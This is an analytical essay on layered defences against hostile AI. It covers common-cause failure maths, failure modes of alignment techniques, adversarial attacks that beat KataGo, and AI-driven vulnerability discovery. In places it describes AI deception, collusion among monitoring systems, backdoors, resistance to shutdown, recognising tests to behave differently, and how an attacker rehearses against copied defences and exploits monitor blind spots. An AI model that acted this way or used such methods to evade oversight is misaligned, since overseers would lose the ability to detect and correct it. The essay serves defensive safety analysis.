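*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The calculation it sets out is simple in principle. If the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their separate chances of failure.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safeguard that fails one time in a hundred with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. The single safeguard leaves a 1% chance of disaster. If the ten fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, so ten mediocre safeguards are far better than one good one. But if the ten always fail on the same occasions, the chance of disaster is 10%, the same as with only one of them.

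Real layers usually fall somewhere between these extremes. The general rule is

P(all fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed) × …

and so on through the layers. What matters about a new layer is how often it fails in the cases where the earlier ones have already failed, which may be much more often than it fails overall. Suppose the first layer fails one time in ten, and each of the other nine fails half the time once those before it have failed. The total is 0.1 × 0.5^9, or about one in 5,000. That is two million times the chance for independent layers.

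The best-known example of common-cause failure also comes from nuclear power. In 2011 a tsunami disabled all but one of the emergency diesel generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, because the water reached either the generators or the electrical equipment they needed. The plant had plenty of redundancy but not enough diversity. The generator that kept working used air cooling instead of seawater and stood above the basements where most of the others flooded.

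Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for such events, called the beta-factor model. Let *p* be the chance that any one layer fails, *n* the number of layers, and *b* the share of a layer's failures that come from a common cause, which disables every layer at once. Then the chance that all the layers fail is approximately

P = bp + ((1 − b)p)^n.

All the layers can fail together either because a common cause strikes or because each one fails separately. Suppose there are ten layers, each with a probability *p* = 0.1 of failing, and a common cause is behind a tenth of those failures. The chance that the common cause strikes is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The chance that all ten layers fail separately is 0.09^10, or about 3.5 × 10^−11, which is too small to matter. The total is therefore about one in a hundred, compared with one in ten billion if the layers failed independently.

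| Number of layers | All independent (*b* = 0) | 1% of failures shared (*b* = 0.01) | 10% of failures shared (*b* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0108 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0107 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |

When a tenth of failures are shared, ten layers protect no better than two independent ones. The chance that all the layers fail can never drop below *bp*, where *b* is the share of failures that are shared by every layer and *p* is the chance that any one layer fails. Three layers already bring it close to that limit. Adding more similar layers then barely reduces the risk, while halving *b* halves it.

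This changes which safeguards are worth adding. Suppose defenders have those ten layers and can add an eleventh. A layer that fails only one time in a hundred, but always when the common cause strikes, leaves the risk at 0.01. A layer that fails three times in ten, but for unrelated reasons, cuts it to 0.003. The second layer is the better addition, even though it fails thirty times as often. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often prioritise techniques with unusual failure modes over more reliable ones that fail along with the rest.

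Even a small doubt about whether layers are independent can account for almost all of the estimated risk. Suppose each of ten layers has a 10% chance of failing. If the layers are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion. But someone who is 99.9% sure they are independent, and gives a 0.1% chance to their being perfectly correlated, should estimate the risk at about 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a million times higher.

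The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables every layer, when a real one may disable six and leave four. It also needs a value for *b*, which engineers estimate from records of past failures. AI developers have few such records, so nobody can say whether *b* for an AI company's safeguards is nearer to 0.01 or to 0.5. An attacker that looks for shared weaknesses would make *b* larger. Regulators require some nuclear operators to estimate the probabilities of particular accidents and keep them below set limits, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI companies' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk.

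Defenders can still look for likely common causes of failure before they have any figures. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that safeguards rely on partly separate observations, models and authority. For example, two reviewers who answer to the same manager may both give in when that manager is in a hurry.

Correlation can also weaken a defence that depends on the attacker's mistakes. People should expect about a hundred warnings from a plot among 100 million of Karnofsky's AI copies, but that is only an average. Copies of one model may nearly all keep the secret, or fail in the same way at the same time. A 99% chance of no warnings and a 1% chance of 10,000 would also give an average of a hundred.

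### Whether alignment techniques fail for the same reasons

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. They asked which conditions would defeat several of these techniques at once.

Two of the seven techniques train a model on ratings of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the ratings, and in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI supplies them by applying written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker teacher trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model will outperform the teacher. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and developers train those AIs to reproduce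 the combined result. Representation engineering finds the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens that activity. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals.

They checked each technique against seven failure modes:

- Cost: the technique sacrifices so much performance or money that developers won't use it.
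- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend that they share their makers' goals.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people instead.
- Spillover: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas (researchers call this "emergent misalignment").
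- Checking: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: a model applies what it learned in alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique liable to fail under that condition.

| | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
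| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| IDA | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three cheapest training methods, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, share five failure modes, so a developer who used all three would still have no protection against them. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have exactly the same failure modes, so adding one to the other provides no extra protection. Dangerous generalisation is the most widely shared failure mode and affects every technique except Scientist AI.

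Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by reasoning about how each technique works, supported by published experiments where any existed. For example, RLHF is not vulnerable to collusion because its ratings come only from people, but it fails at very high capability because people can't assess the answers they are rating. They also doubt that debate would work at every level of capability, since gorillas could not judge a debate between humans in any format.

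Some experimental evidence supports the general worry that layered defences can fail together. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave language models a hidden "backdoor", a tendency to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in the input. Three standard forms of safety training, including RLHF, had looked like separate layers of defence, but they shared a weakness and could not reliably remove the backdoor even in combination.

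The most hopeful combination in the table is debate with representation engineering. Together they cover every condition except dangerous generalisation, and neither has a clearly prohibitive cost. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading AI system, or that the two techniques are compatible. Developers can't simply combine the techniques whose weaknesses overlap least, because some need different kinds of model. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering all fit the way models are built today, while Scientist AI would need a different design.

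The individual verdicts are less secure than the overall pattern, because Dung and Mai's text contradicts their table in places. The table lists neither deception nor collusion as a failure mode of IDA, but they accept in the text that its AIs may be prone to both. They count extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text, where the table has a question mark. At one point they treat deception as representation engineering's only weakness, although the table and their earlier discussion also include dangerous generalisation.

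Some entries also depend on others. Debate is rated "no" for deception because of mathematical results showing that, under idealised assumptions, an honest debater can expose a dishonest one. If both debaters were deceptive and colluded, neither would expose the other. Representation engineering is rated favourably for very capable systems, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current methods of detecting deception from a model's internal computations are not robust or reliable. Those methods are related to representation engineering, though not the same, so the finding is a reason for caution.

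A table of yes-or-no entries is not enough to estimate *b* in the beta-factor model. Dung and Mai call something a failure mode if it gives a technique a "non-negligible chance" of failing, so two techniques with the same failure mode need not fail on the same occasions. A failure mode that is very unlikely to arise adds little risk even if every technique has it. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and don't claim that either list is complete. The analysis gives good reason to distrust the figure of 10^−10, but it doesn't provide an alternative estimate.

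They also left out monitoring, safety testing and government controls, which they consider promising additional layers because these work so differently from the seven techniques they studied. All seven try to stop an AI from becoming hostile, so if a hostile model exists, they have already failed on that model. The techniques still matter to the defence because the AI systems that help people would probably have been trained in similar ways. A flaw that made the attacker hostile might also have made the AI systems monitoring it unreliable, which would give much of the defence a common cause of failure.

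### The bottleneck argument

Even very different layers all depend on people to design them, pay for them and switch them on. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, call this "bottlenecking". Every safety mechanism depends on fallible programmers, regulators or physical devices, and there is a limit to how reliable these can become. In the beta-factor model, the total risk cannot fall below the risk from a bottleneck that all the layers share. If one team configures every layer and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making an error that disables them all, adding more layers cannot bring the risk below one in a thousand.

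From this they build an argument that safety measures could do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not save her, but it will let her climb higher, so that she dies instead of breaking a few bones. It would be better to refuse. The corresponding argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen, where "serious" means directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
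2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, by postponing that failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle, and invite anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They don't extend the argument to door locks or sterile surgical instruments, because locking a door does not help burglars become more dangerous.

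Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that bottlenecks limit how good safety can get, and that near-perfect safety requires fine control, while doing damage does not. They suggest that hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. If defenders use AI to keep up, the balance between safety and danger will fluctuate, and a brief period when danger is ahead may be enough for the defences to fail.

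This answer shows that perfect safety is impossible, but not that disaster is certain within any period people care about. If bottlenecks leave a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every year, the chance of a disaster ever happening stays below 2%. Cappelen and colleagues are right only if the risk stops falling at some level and that level is high. It is plausible that the risk stops falling, but they do not show that the level would be high.

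Another reply is mitigation, which accepts that the climber will fall but puts a net under her. Cappelen and colleagues respond that mitigation faces the same bottlenecks, and that undoing damage is harder than causing it. They concede that some measures both help prevent a failure and reduce its harm, and that these might be worthwhile even if the climber gets higher before she falls. This is a large concession, because many layers limit damage as well as preventing it. For example, limiting how many computers one AI can reach makes a break-in less likely to succeed and less harmful if it does.

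The last group of replies, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, looks beyond the first failure. People might learn from a severe accident, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm. Another reply imagines a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first disaster worse, because the town is then the first place destroyed, but it is obviously the right thing to do. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village but doubt that AI disasters are fixed in advance in the same way. To the reply about learning, they answer that if safeguards make one climb worse, safeguards will make each later climb worse too.

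The village example shows a weakness in the argument. A fall from four feet helps the climber only if she then stops climbing. If she starts again, she will still fall from the greater height later. Withholding safeguards therefore helps only if a small early disaster would make people stop or change course. But Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would learn enough from a severe failure to make up for it, and it is hard to see why they would learn more from a mild one.

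The third premise is also false of some safeguards. Chalk helps a climber go higher, but a rule that she must stop at ten feet does not. Limits on how powerful a system developers may build, or a shutdown that lasts until they understand what went wrong, can hold back the growth in power that the argument depends on. The argument is stronger against safeguards meant to let development continue. OpenAI's rebuilt safeguards allowed its staff to resume using a model that was more persistent than its predecessors, as the chalk argument predicts. But the earlier failures had done little harm, and the company used them to write new tests and start monitoring whole sequences of actions, as someone who believes in learning from failure would have predicted.

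## What changes when the attacker chooses where to strike

The calculations for layered defences treat failures as random. At Fukushima, the tsunami happened to flood the basements where most of the generators stood. An adaptive attacker would have looked for those basements, and might have waited until the one air-cooled generator was out for repair. Accident records are therefore a poor guide to how often deliberate attacks will succeed, even if the layers and their flaws are the same.

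### How an attacker lines up the holes

Suppose there are 1,000 methods of attacking a system, and each of three layers fails against 100 of them, independently of the other layers. A fault that strikes at random gets past all three layers one time in a thousand, as the multiplication rule predicts. But among the 1,000 methods there is on average one that all three layers miss, and a 63% chance that there is at least one. An attacker that knows which method it is will get through every time, even though the layers are still independent. The risk from an attacker that knows the defences therefore depends on the best method available to it, rather than on the average method, which determines the risk from accidents.

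Anthropic's AI monitor missed the same half of its test attacks in every trial. An attacker that knew which attacks the monitor missed could have used only those, and it would have caught none of them.

Adding layers of defence makes methods that get past all of them rarer. If ten layers each miss a tenth of all methods, and their weaknesses are independent, only one method in ten billion gets past every layer. An attacker with 1,000 methods to choose from would almost certainly have none that works. But the number of methods grows quickly when an attack has several steps. A plan with ten steps and ten options at each step has ten billion variants, and on the same assumptions about one of them would get through.

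The attacker also has to find that variant, and how hard this is depends on what it learns from failure. The burglar with a million codes to try would need at most 60 tries if each dial clicked when its digit was right. An attacker gains the same kind of advantage when it can tell which layer stopped it and can change that part of its plan while keeping the rest. For ten layers that each let through one attempt in ten, the average number of attempts needed then falls from ten billion to 100. Defenders therefore have good reason to reveal as little as possible about why an attempt failed.

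This is an objection to Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques. Knowing how often techniques normally fail together is not much use if an intelligent adversary can make several fail at once. On this view, people who work on AI safety should borrow from fields with intelligent opponents, such as computer security, before borrowing from nuclear engineering.

Dung and Mai include deception and collusion among their seven failure modes, but they treat each as a condition that either holds or doesn't. An adversarial model could choose when to deceive and when to collude. They also worry much more about general failure modes, which many techniques can share, than about specific ones, which affect only one family of techniques, because the general ones could make many layers fail together. That is right for accidents, but an attacker could exploit a different specific weakness in each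 layer, and the specific failure modes would then matter just as much.

Shared weaknesses still matter against an attacker, and the objection goes too far if it denies this. An attacker can beat ten layers with one discovery if they share a weakness, but needs ten discoveries if their weaknesses are unrelated, and defenders might notice the search for any of them. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve, in case conditions change. For example, if AI systems began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a training method that makes such resistance less likely. A reserve also helps against an attacker that studies the defences, because the attacker can't practise against methods that aren't yet in use.

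### One strong layer or many weak ones

If an attacker can choose which weak points to strike, defenders might do better to put all their effort into a single layer that has very few. OscarD argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (2025) that a sufficiently capable attacker may get past any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. For example, no number of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs would stop a government's hackers if they could use flaws that nobody else knew about, so one highly secure layer would be better.

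Whether several layers of safeguards protect better than one good safeguard depends on why the layers fail. In Dung and Mai's comparison, ten mediocre safeguards beat one good one as long as they failed by chance and independently. If each safeguard instead stops everyone below the same level of skill, an attacker who can beat one of the ten can beat them all, and the one good safeguard protects ten times better. Real attacks involve both luck and skill, but the more capable the attacker, the closer the situation is to the second case. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that attackers could often get past chatbot safeguards even when developers had stacked several layers.

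Another commenter objects that safety engineers never treat this as a choice. They add a second barrier because even a very good one may fail, and they don't then weaken the first. OscarD replies that budgets are limited, so money spent on one layer is not available for another. Extra layers also make the system harder to understand, and their interactions can give an attacker new openings.

To show that a superintelligence is safe, OscarD would much prefer one strong, simple argument to many weaker ones. But such arguments are hard to find, and even a convincing one may contain an unnoticed mistake. If defenders rely on a single layer and there is a 5% chance that the argument for it is unsound, they can't claim that the risk is much below 5% unless something else would protect them.

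Weak layers can also be useful without stopping anyone. Like an army's forward positions, they slow and weaken the attacker, and OscarD adds that they can warn the defenders. Considering an attacker that can try more than once helps show how much a warning is worth.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

Let *q* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and let *d* be the chance that the defenders catch the attacker after an attempt that fails. The attacker keeps trying until it succeeds or they catch it. It can succeed at once, or it can fail unnoticed and be back where it started, so its overall chance of success *S* satisfies

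S = q + (1 − q)(1 − d)S.

Solving for *S* gives

S = q / (q + (1 − q)d).

Suppose an attempt has one chance in a thousand of succeeding. If the defenders catch the attacker after one failure in ten, *S* is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1), or about 1%. If they catch it after one failure in a thousand, *S* is about 50%. The defences are equally hard to break in both cases, but the attacker gets about ten attempts on average in the first and about 500 in the second.

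| Chance that one attempt succeeds (*q*) | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.01 | *d* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

When both numbers are small, the attacker's odds are roughly *q* to *d*. Making failed attempts ten times more likely to be detected then helps the defender as much as making the system ten times harder to break.

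This supports the case for weak layers, if they raise alarms. Suppose *q* and *d* are both 0.001, and the defenders add a layer that stops only a fifth of the attacks that would have succeeded. If the layer is silent, the attacker's overall chance falls from 50% to 44%. If the layer also raises *d* to 0.1, the chance falls to 0.8%. A layer that only slows the attacker makes no difference in this model unless the defenders use the extra time to repair something or look harder.

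Detection also has to lead to action. Suppose a monitor flags half of all failed attempts, but staff act on only one alarm in a hundred. The effective value of *d* is then 0.005 instead of 0.5, and with *q* at 0.001 the attacker's chance of success rises from 0.2% to 17%. A better monitor could at most double the effective *d*, while acting on every alarm would multiply it by a hundred.

In the model, *q* stays the same from one attempt to the next, but both sides may learn from failures. If the defenders fix enough after each failed attempt to halve *q*, an attacker that starts at 0.001 has less than a 0.2% chance of ever succeeding, even if they never catch it. If the attacker instead learns enough from each failure to double *q*, it has a 72% chance of succeeding within ten attempts if nobody stops it.

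The model also assumes that attempts come one at a time. An AI that could launch 1,000 independent attempts at once, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance that at least one succeeded, and catching it after the first failure would be too late. Its chances then depend on how many attempts it can make before the defenders respond. Nobody has good estimates of *q* or *d* for a highly capable hostile AI, so the model can't predict who would win, but it shows which facts would matter most.

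An attacker with an accurate copy of the defences can rehearse against it, failing as often as it likes with no chance of detection (*d* = 0). Any attack with some chance of success will eventually work on the copy. The attacker then needs only one attempt against the real defences, though that attempt's chance of success depends on how closely the copy matches them.

### Weak programs that beat KataGo

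Experiments with the board game Go show how much an attacker can achieve by practising unseen. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and capture each other's stones by surrounding them completely. When the experiments began, KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public and far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. The adversaries played against a copy of KataGo that never changed, however many games they lost, and they could check how its neural network would respond to any position.

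The first adversary got KataGo to end games too early and so lose under the scoring rules used for computer play. It won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, although training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from ending games early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

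The researchers then trained another adversary against the patched version of KataGo, and it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture, too late for an alarm to help.

The ring attack won 97% of games when the original KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The attack still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer. Yet the attacking program was so bad at Go in general that amateurs could beat it.

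A person could use the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from records of the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. People had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before their deliberate search found it.

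### Three attempts to defend it

The ring attack looks easy to fix, since people can explain it to a beginner in a few minutes. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- Practice positions: from December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions where a ring attack was under way.
- Repeated rounds: the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times.
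- A different design: they built a Go program on a vision transformer, another type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was the cause of the problem. The new program played at about the level of the best humans.

They then trained adversaries against each defended program. The cost in the last column includes any earlier adversary from which the training started.

| Defence | Adversary | Positions the defender examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost, as a share of the defender's |
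|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Practice positions, to December 2023 | new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice positions, to May 2024 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Practice positions, to May 2024 | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Repeated rounds | last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Repeated rounds | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
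| Different design | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The defences did work against attacks that KataGo had already encountered. After training on the practice positions, it never lost to the original adversary. In the repeated rounds, it quickly learned to beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time. But these adversaries were no longer adapting. An adversary that could train against the improved program found a way to win again, usually with a slightly different ring. A human would find the new rings no harder to deal with than the old ones, but KataGo had not learned how to handle rings in general.

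The defences gave some protection. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round version won only 4% when that version examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512. The different design looks computationally demanding to attack mainly because the researchers trained it only briefly. Adapting the old adversary to it took less computing power than training the program itself.

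The vision transformer result matters for layered defence in general, because a defender might well have treated a different design as a source of diversity. The original adversary still won 2.5% of games against the new program, without ever having trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself and so never meets an opponent that plays differently. If so, the two programs shared a cause of failure in their training, which changing the network did not remove.

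Another design change worked somewhat better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network in one program and cut an adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. That is a large improvement, but a 24% success rate is still enough for an attacker that can choose its moment and try repeatedly.

The same pattern appears outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on software that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the software cut successful attacks on its main weakness from 36,610 to 1,339. A new attacking program then found another weakness, which accounted for most of its successes. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes a long cycle in which researchers design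 a defence against one kind of attack and others get past it with a different kind.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that the offence-defence balance in Go, meaning the resources a defender needs to offset those used in an attack, favours the attacker. But in their repeated rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them, which complicates that claim. The adversary still won, because it moved last. A defender who noticed each new attack and repaired the weakness promptly might do much better. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that update while an adversary is still learning, so that the attacker has no fixed target.

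### Who can exploit whose weaknesses

The Go experiments weaken the case for relying on a very capable AI monitor. KataGo lost to attackers that were far worse at Go than it was, even though Go favours the defender by allowing only a limited set of moves. An AI that guards a company's computers faces a much wider range of attacks. It could be excellent on average and still have a weakness that a less capable attacker could find.

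A human checking KataGo's moves would have foreseen many of these defeats. Tseng and colleagues report that an amateur could defend against the attacks virtually 100% of the time. Humans and AI monitors make different mistakes, which is a reason to combine them even where the AI is better on average. Adding humans would help less against attacks that people can't understand.

The same results give some hope to people facing a stronger opponent. The adversary beat KataGo, which could beat any professional, yet amateurs beat the adversary. This weakens the argument from Elo ratings, which place every player on a single scale. On that scale, a program that loses to amateurs should have practically no chance against KataGo. A hostile superintelligence might likewise have weaknesses people could exploit, however large its overall advantage.

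People can also beat a stronger program without finding such a weakness. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest professional Go player, beat KataGo two games to one. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he started each game with a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points. He had five hours to think, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), these conditions were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance, because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

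Shin lost the first game badly. In the second he chose an opening that filled much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, and won by four and a half points. He won the last game by eleven and a half. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits his comeback to avoiding fights and securing territory. Smerdon had protected his extra knight in much the same way. Three games are not much evidence, but they suggest that simplifying the contest works in Go, as in chess, if the weaker side has a large enough head start.

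The adversaries started with no advantage over KataGo, but they won because they could practise against a copy of it that never changed. In a contest between people and a hostile AI, it would matter a great deal which side could do this. At first it might be the people, because a developer that has a model's weights can run a frozen copy thousands of times, erase its memory after each test and look for situations in which it fails. But a hostile AI might recognise a test and behave differently, whereas KataGo played the same way whether or not the game mattered.

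An AI could also rehearse against any defence it can copy. Publicly available security software is easy to copy, and an attacker could study it for months without alerting anyone. A company's private alarm system and the judgement of the people on duty are harder to reproduce, and an AI that had to learn about them through real attempts would risk discovery each time.

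## Computer networks: finding flaws, fixing them and ruling them out

Defenders can privately search a copy of their software for flaws, just as an attacker can, and a flaw they fix stays fixed. The offence-defence balance in computer networks therefore depends largely on who finds each flaw first and how long repairs take.

### The race for each flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do something its owner doesn't allow. It is a zero-day if the software's maintainers don't yet know about it. Attackers and defenders both begin by looking for odd behaviour and working out whether it is dangerous. An attacker then only has to turn the flaw into a working attack, while a defender has to report it to the maintainers, who must write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. After that, everyone who runs the software has to install the fix. A hospital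 may be slow to update a scanner that it uses all day, and the maker of an old router may have stopped writing updates. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who hasn't installed the fix is in more danger than before.

A simple model shows why faster searching can favour the attacker even if both sides are equally good at it. Suppose each side takes *T* days on average to find a particular flaw, with the same chance every day, and defenders then need *L* days to fix it everywhere. The defenders have an even chance of finding it first. The attacker must then go another *L* days without finding it, which has probability e^(−L/T). The chance that the attacker finds the flaw before the repair is complete is therefore

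P = 1 − ½e^(−L/T).

| Average search time (*T*) | Repair time (*L*) | Chance that the attacker finds the flaw in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 60 days | 53% |
| 100 days | 60 days | 73% |
| 10 days | 60 days | 99.9% |
| 10 days | 10 days | 82% |
| 10 days | 1 day | 55% |

If AI makes both sides search a hundred times faster but repairs still take 60 days, the attacker's chance of finding a flaw before it is fixed rises from about half to near certainty. Faster repairs lower that chance, and a head start for the defenders lowers it even more. If searches take ten days on average, repairs take 60, and the defenders get the new AI 90 days before the attacker, they have a 95% chance of finding the flaw in the first 30 days, early enough to fix it before the attacker starts searching. The head start cuts the attacker's chance from 99.9% to 2.5%.

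The model assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use the same AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, so an attacker who searches second will mostly find flaws the defenders already know about. The defenders lose this advantage against an attacker with a better AI, which can find flaws that theirs misses.

### What AI has found and people have fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave defenders access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Checking, reporting and fixing flaws had replaced finding them as the slowest parts of the work. By the same date, according to the company's public count quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated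 vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and knew of fixes for 97.

The gap between findings and fixes then widened. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger in November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

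One in 175 is too low an estimate of the share of AI-found flaws that defenders repair. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Most of the findings had also not reached anyone who could fix them. By VulnCheck's count in September, Anthropic had passed only 9.8% to maintainers, who had fixed about 8% of those.

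Some of the findings may not matter. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are genuine flaws, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of its 34 published reports. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates, and knew of attackers using only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it could trace to Anthropic. The security researcher Bruce Schneier finds "something fishy" in the company's figures and criticises it for withholding details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, the defenders' head start was shorter than it looked, because attackers could already have found the same flaws with another model.

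Too few people are available to handle reported flaws, whether or not the counts are accurate. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so that they could keep up. Unpaid volunteers do most of the security work for software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of websites, according to Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*. The team that handles vulnerability reports for many of those projects stopped work for three weeks in September and October to rest, but still published a record 34 vulnerabilities in September. Its members watched for emergencies during the break and none came, but an adaptive attacker could plan around a break announced in advance.

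Defenders are trying to make the reports more useful as well as more numerous. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that technology companies have also formed coalitions to secure open-source software. More projects now accept reports through a private channel on GitHub, and *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) finds that researchers are using it at record scale. Private reporting gives maintainers time to write a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. None of these efforts yet shortens the time it takes millions of owners to install the fix.

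### How capable the attacking models are

Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack on a company. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a full 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. The model succeeded in three attempts out of ten and completed 22 steps on average. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017 and writes as MalwareTech, argues that this is a poor result because the network was deliberately vulnerable and nobody was defending it. He estimates that each success cost about $8,000 to $42,000, enough for a criminal to hire several people.

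A long attack reverses the arithmetic of layered defence, because the attacker needs every step to work. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would mean a 96% chance of passing each one. Defences that cut the chance of passing each step to 90% would cut the chance of finishing to about 3%, but a better model with a 99% chance at each step would finish 72% of the time. Small changes on either side make a large difference, and the institute found that the success rate was still rising when the model reached its limit on computation. A low score in the spring of 2026 is weak evidence of how later models would perform.

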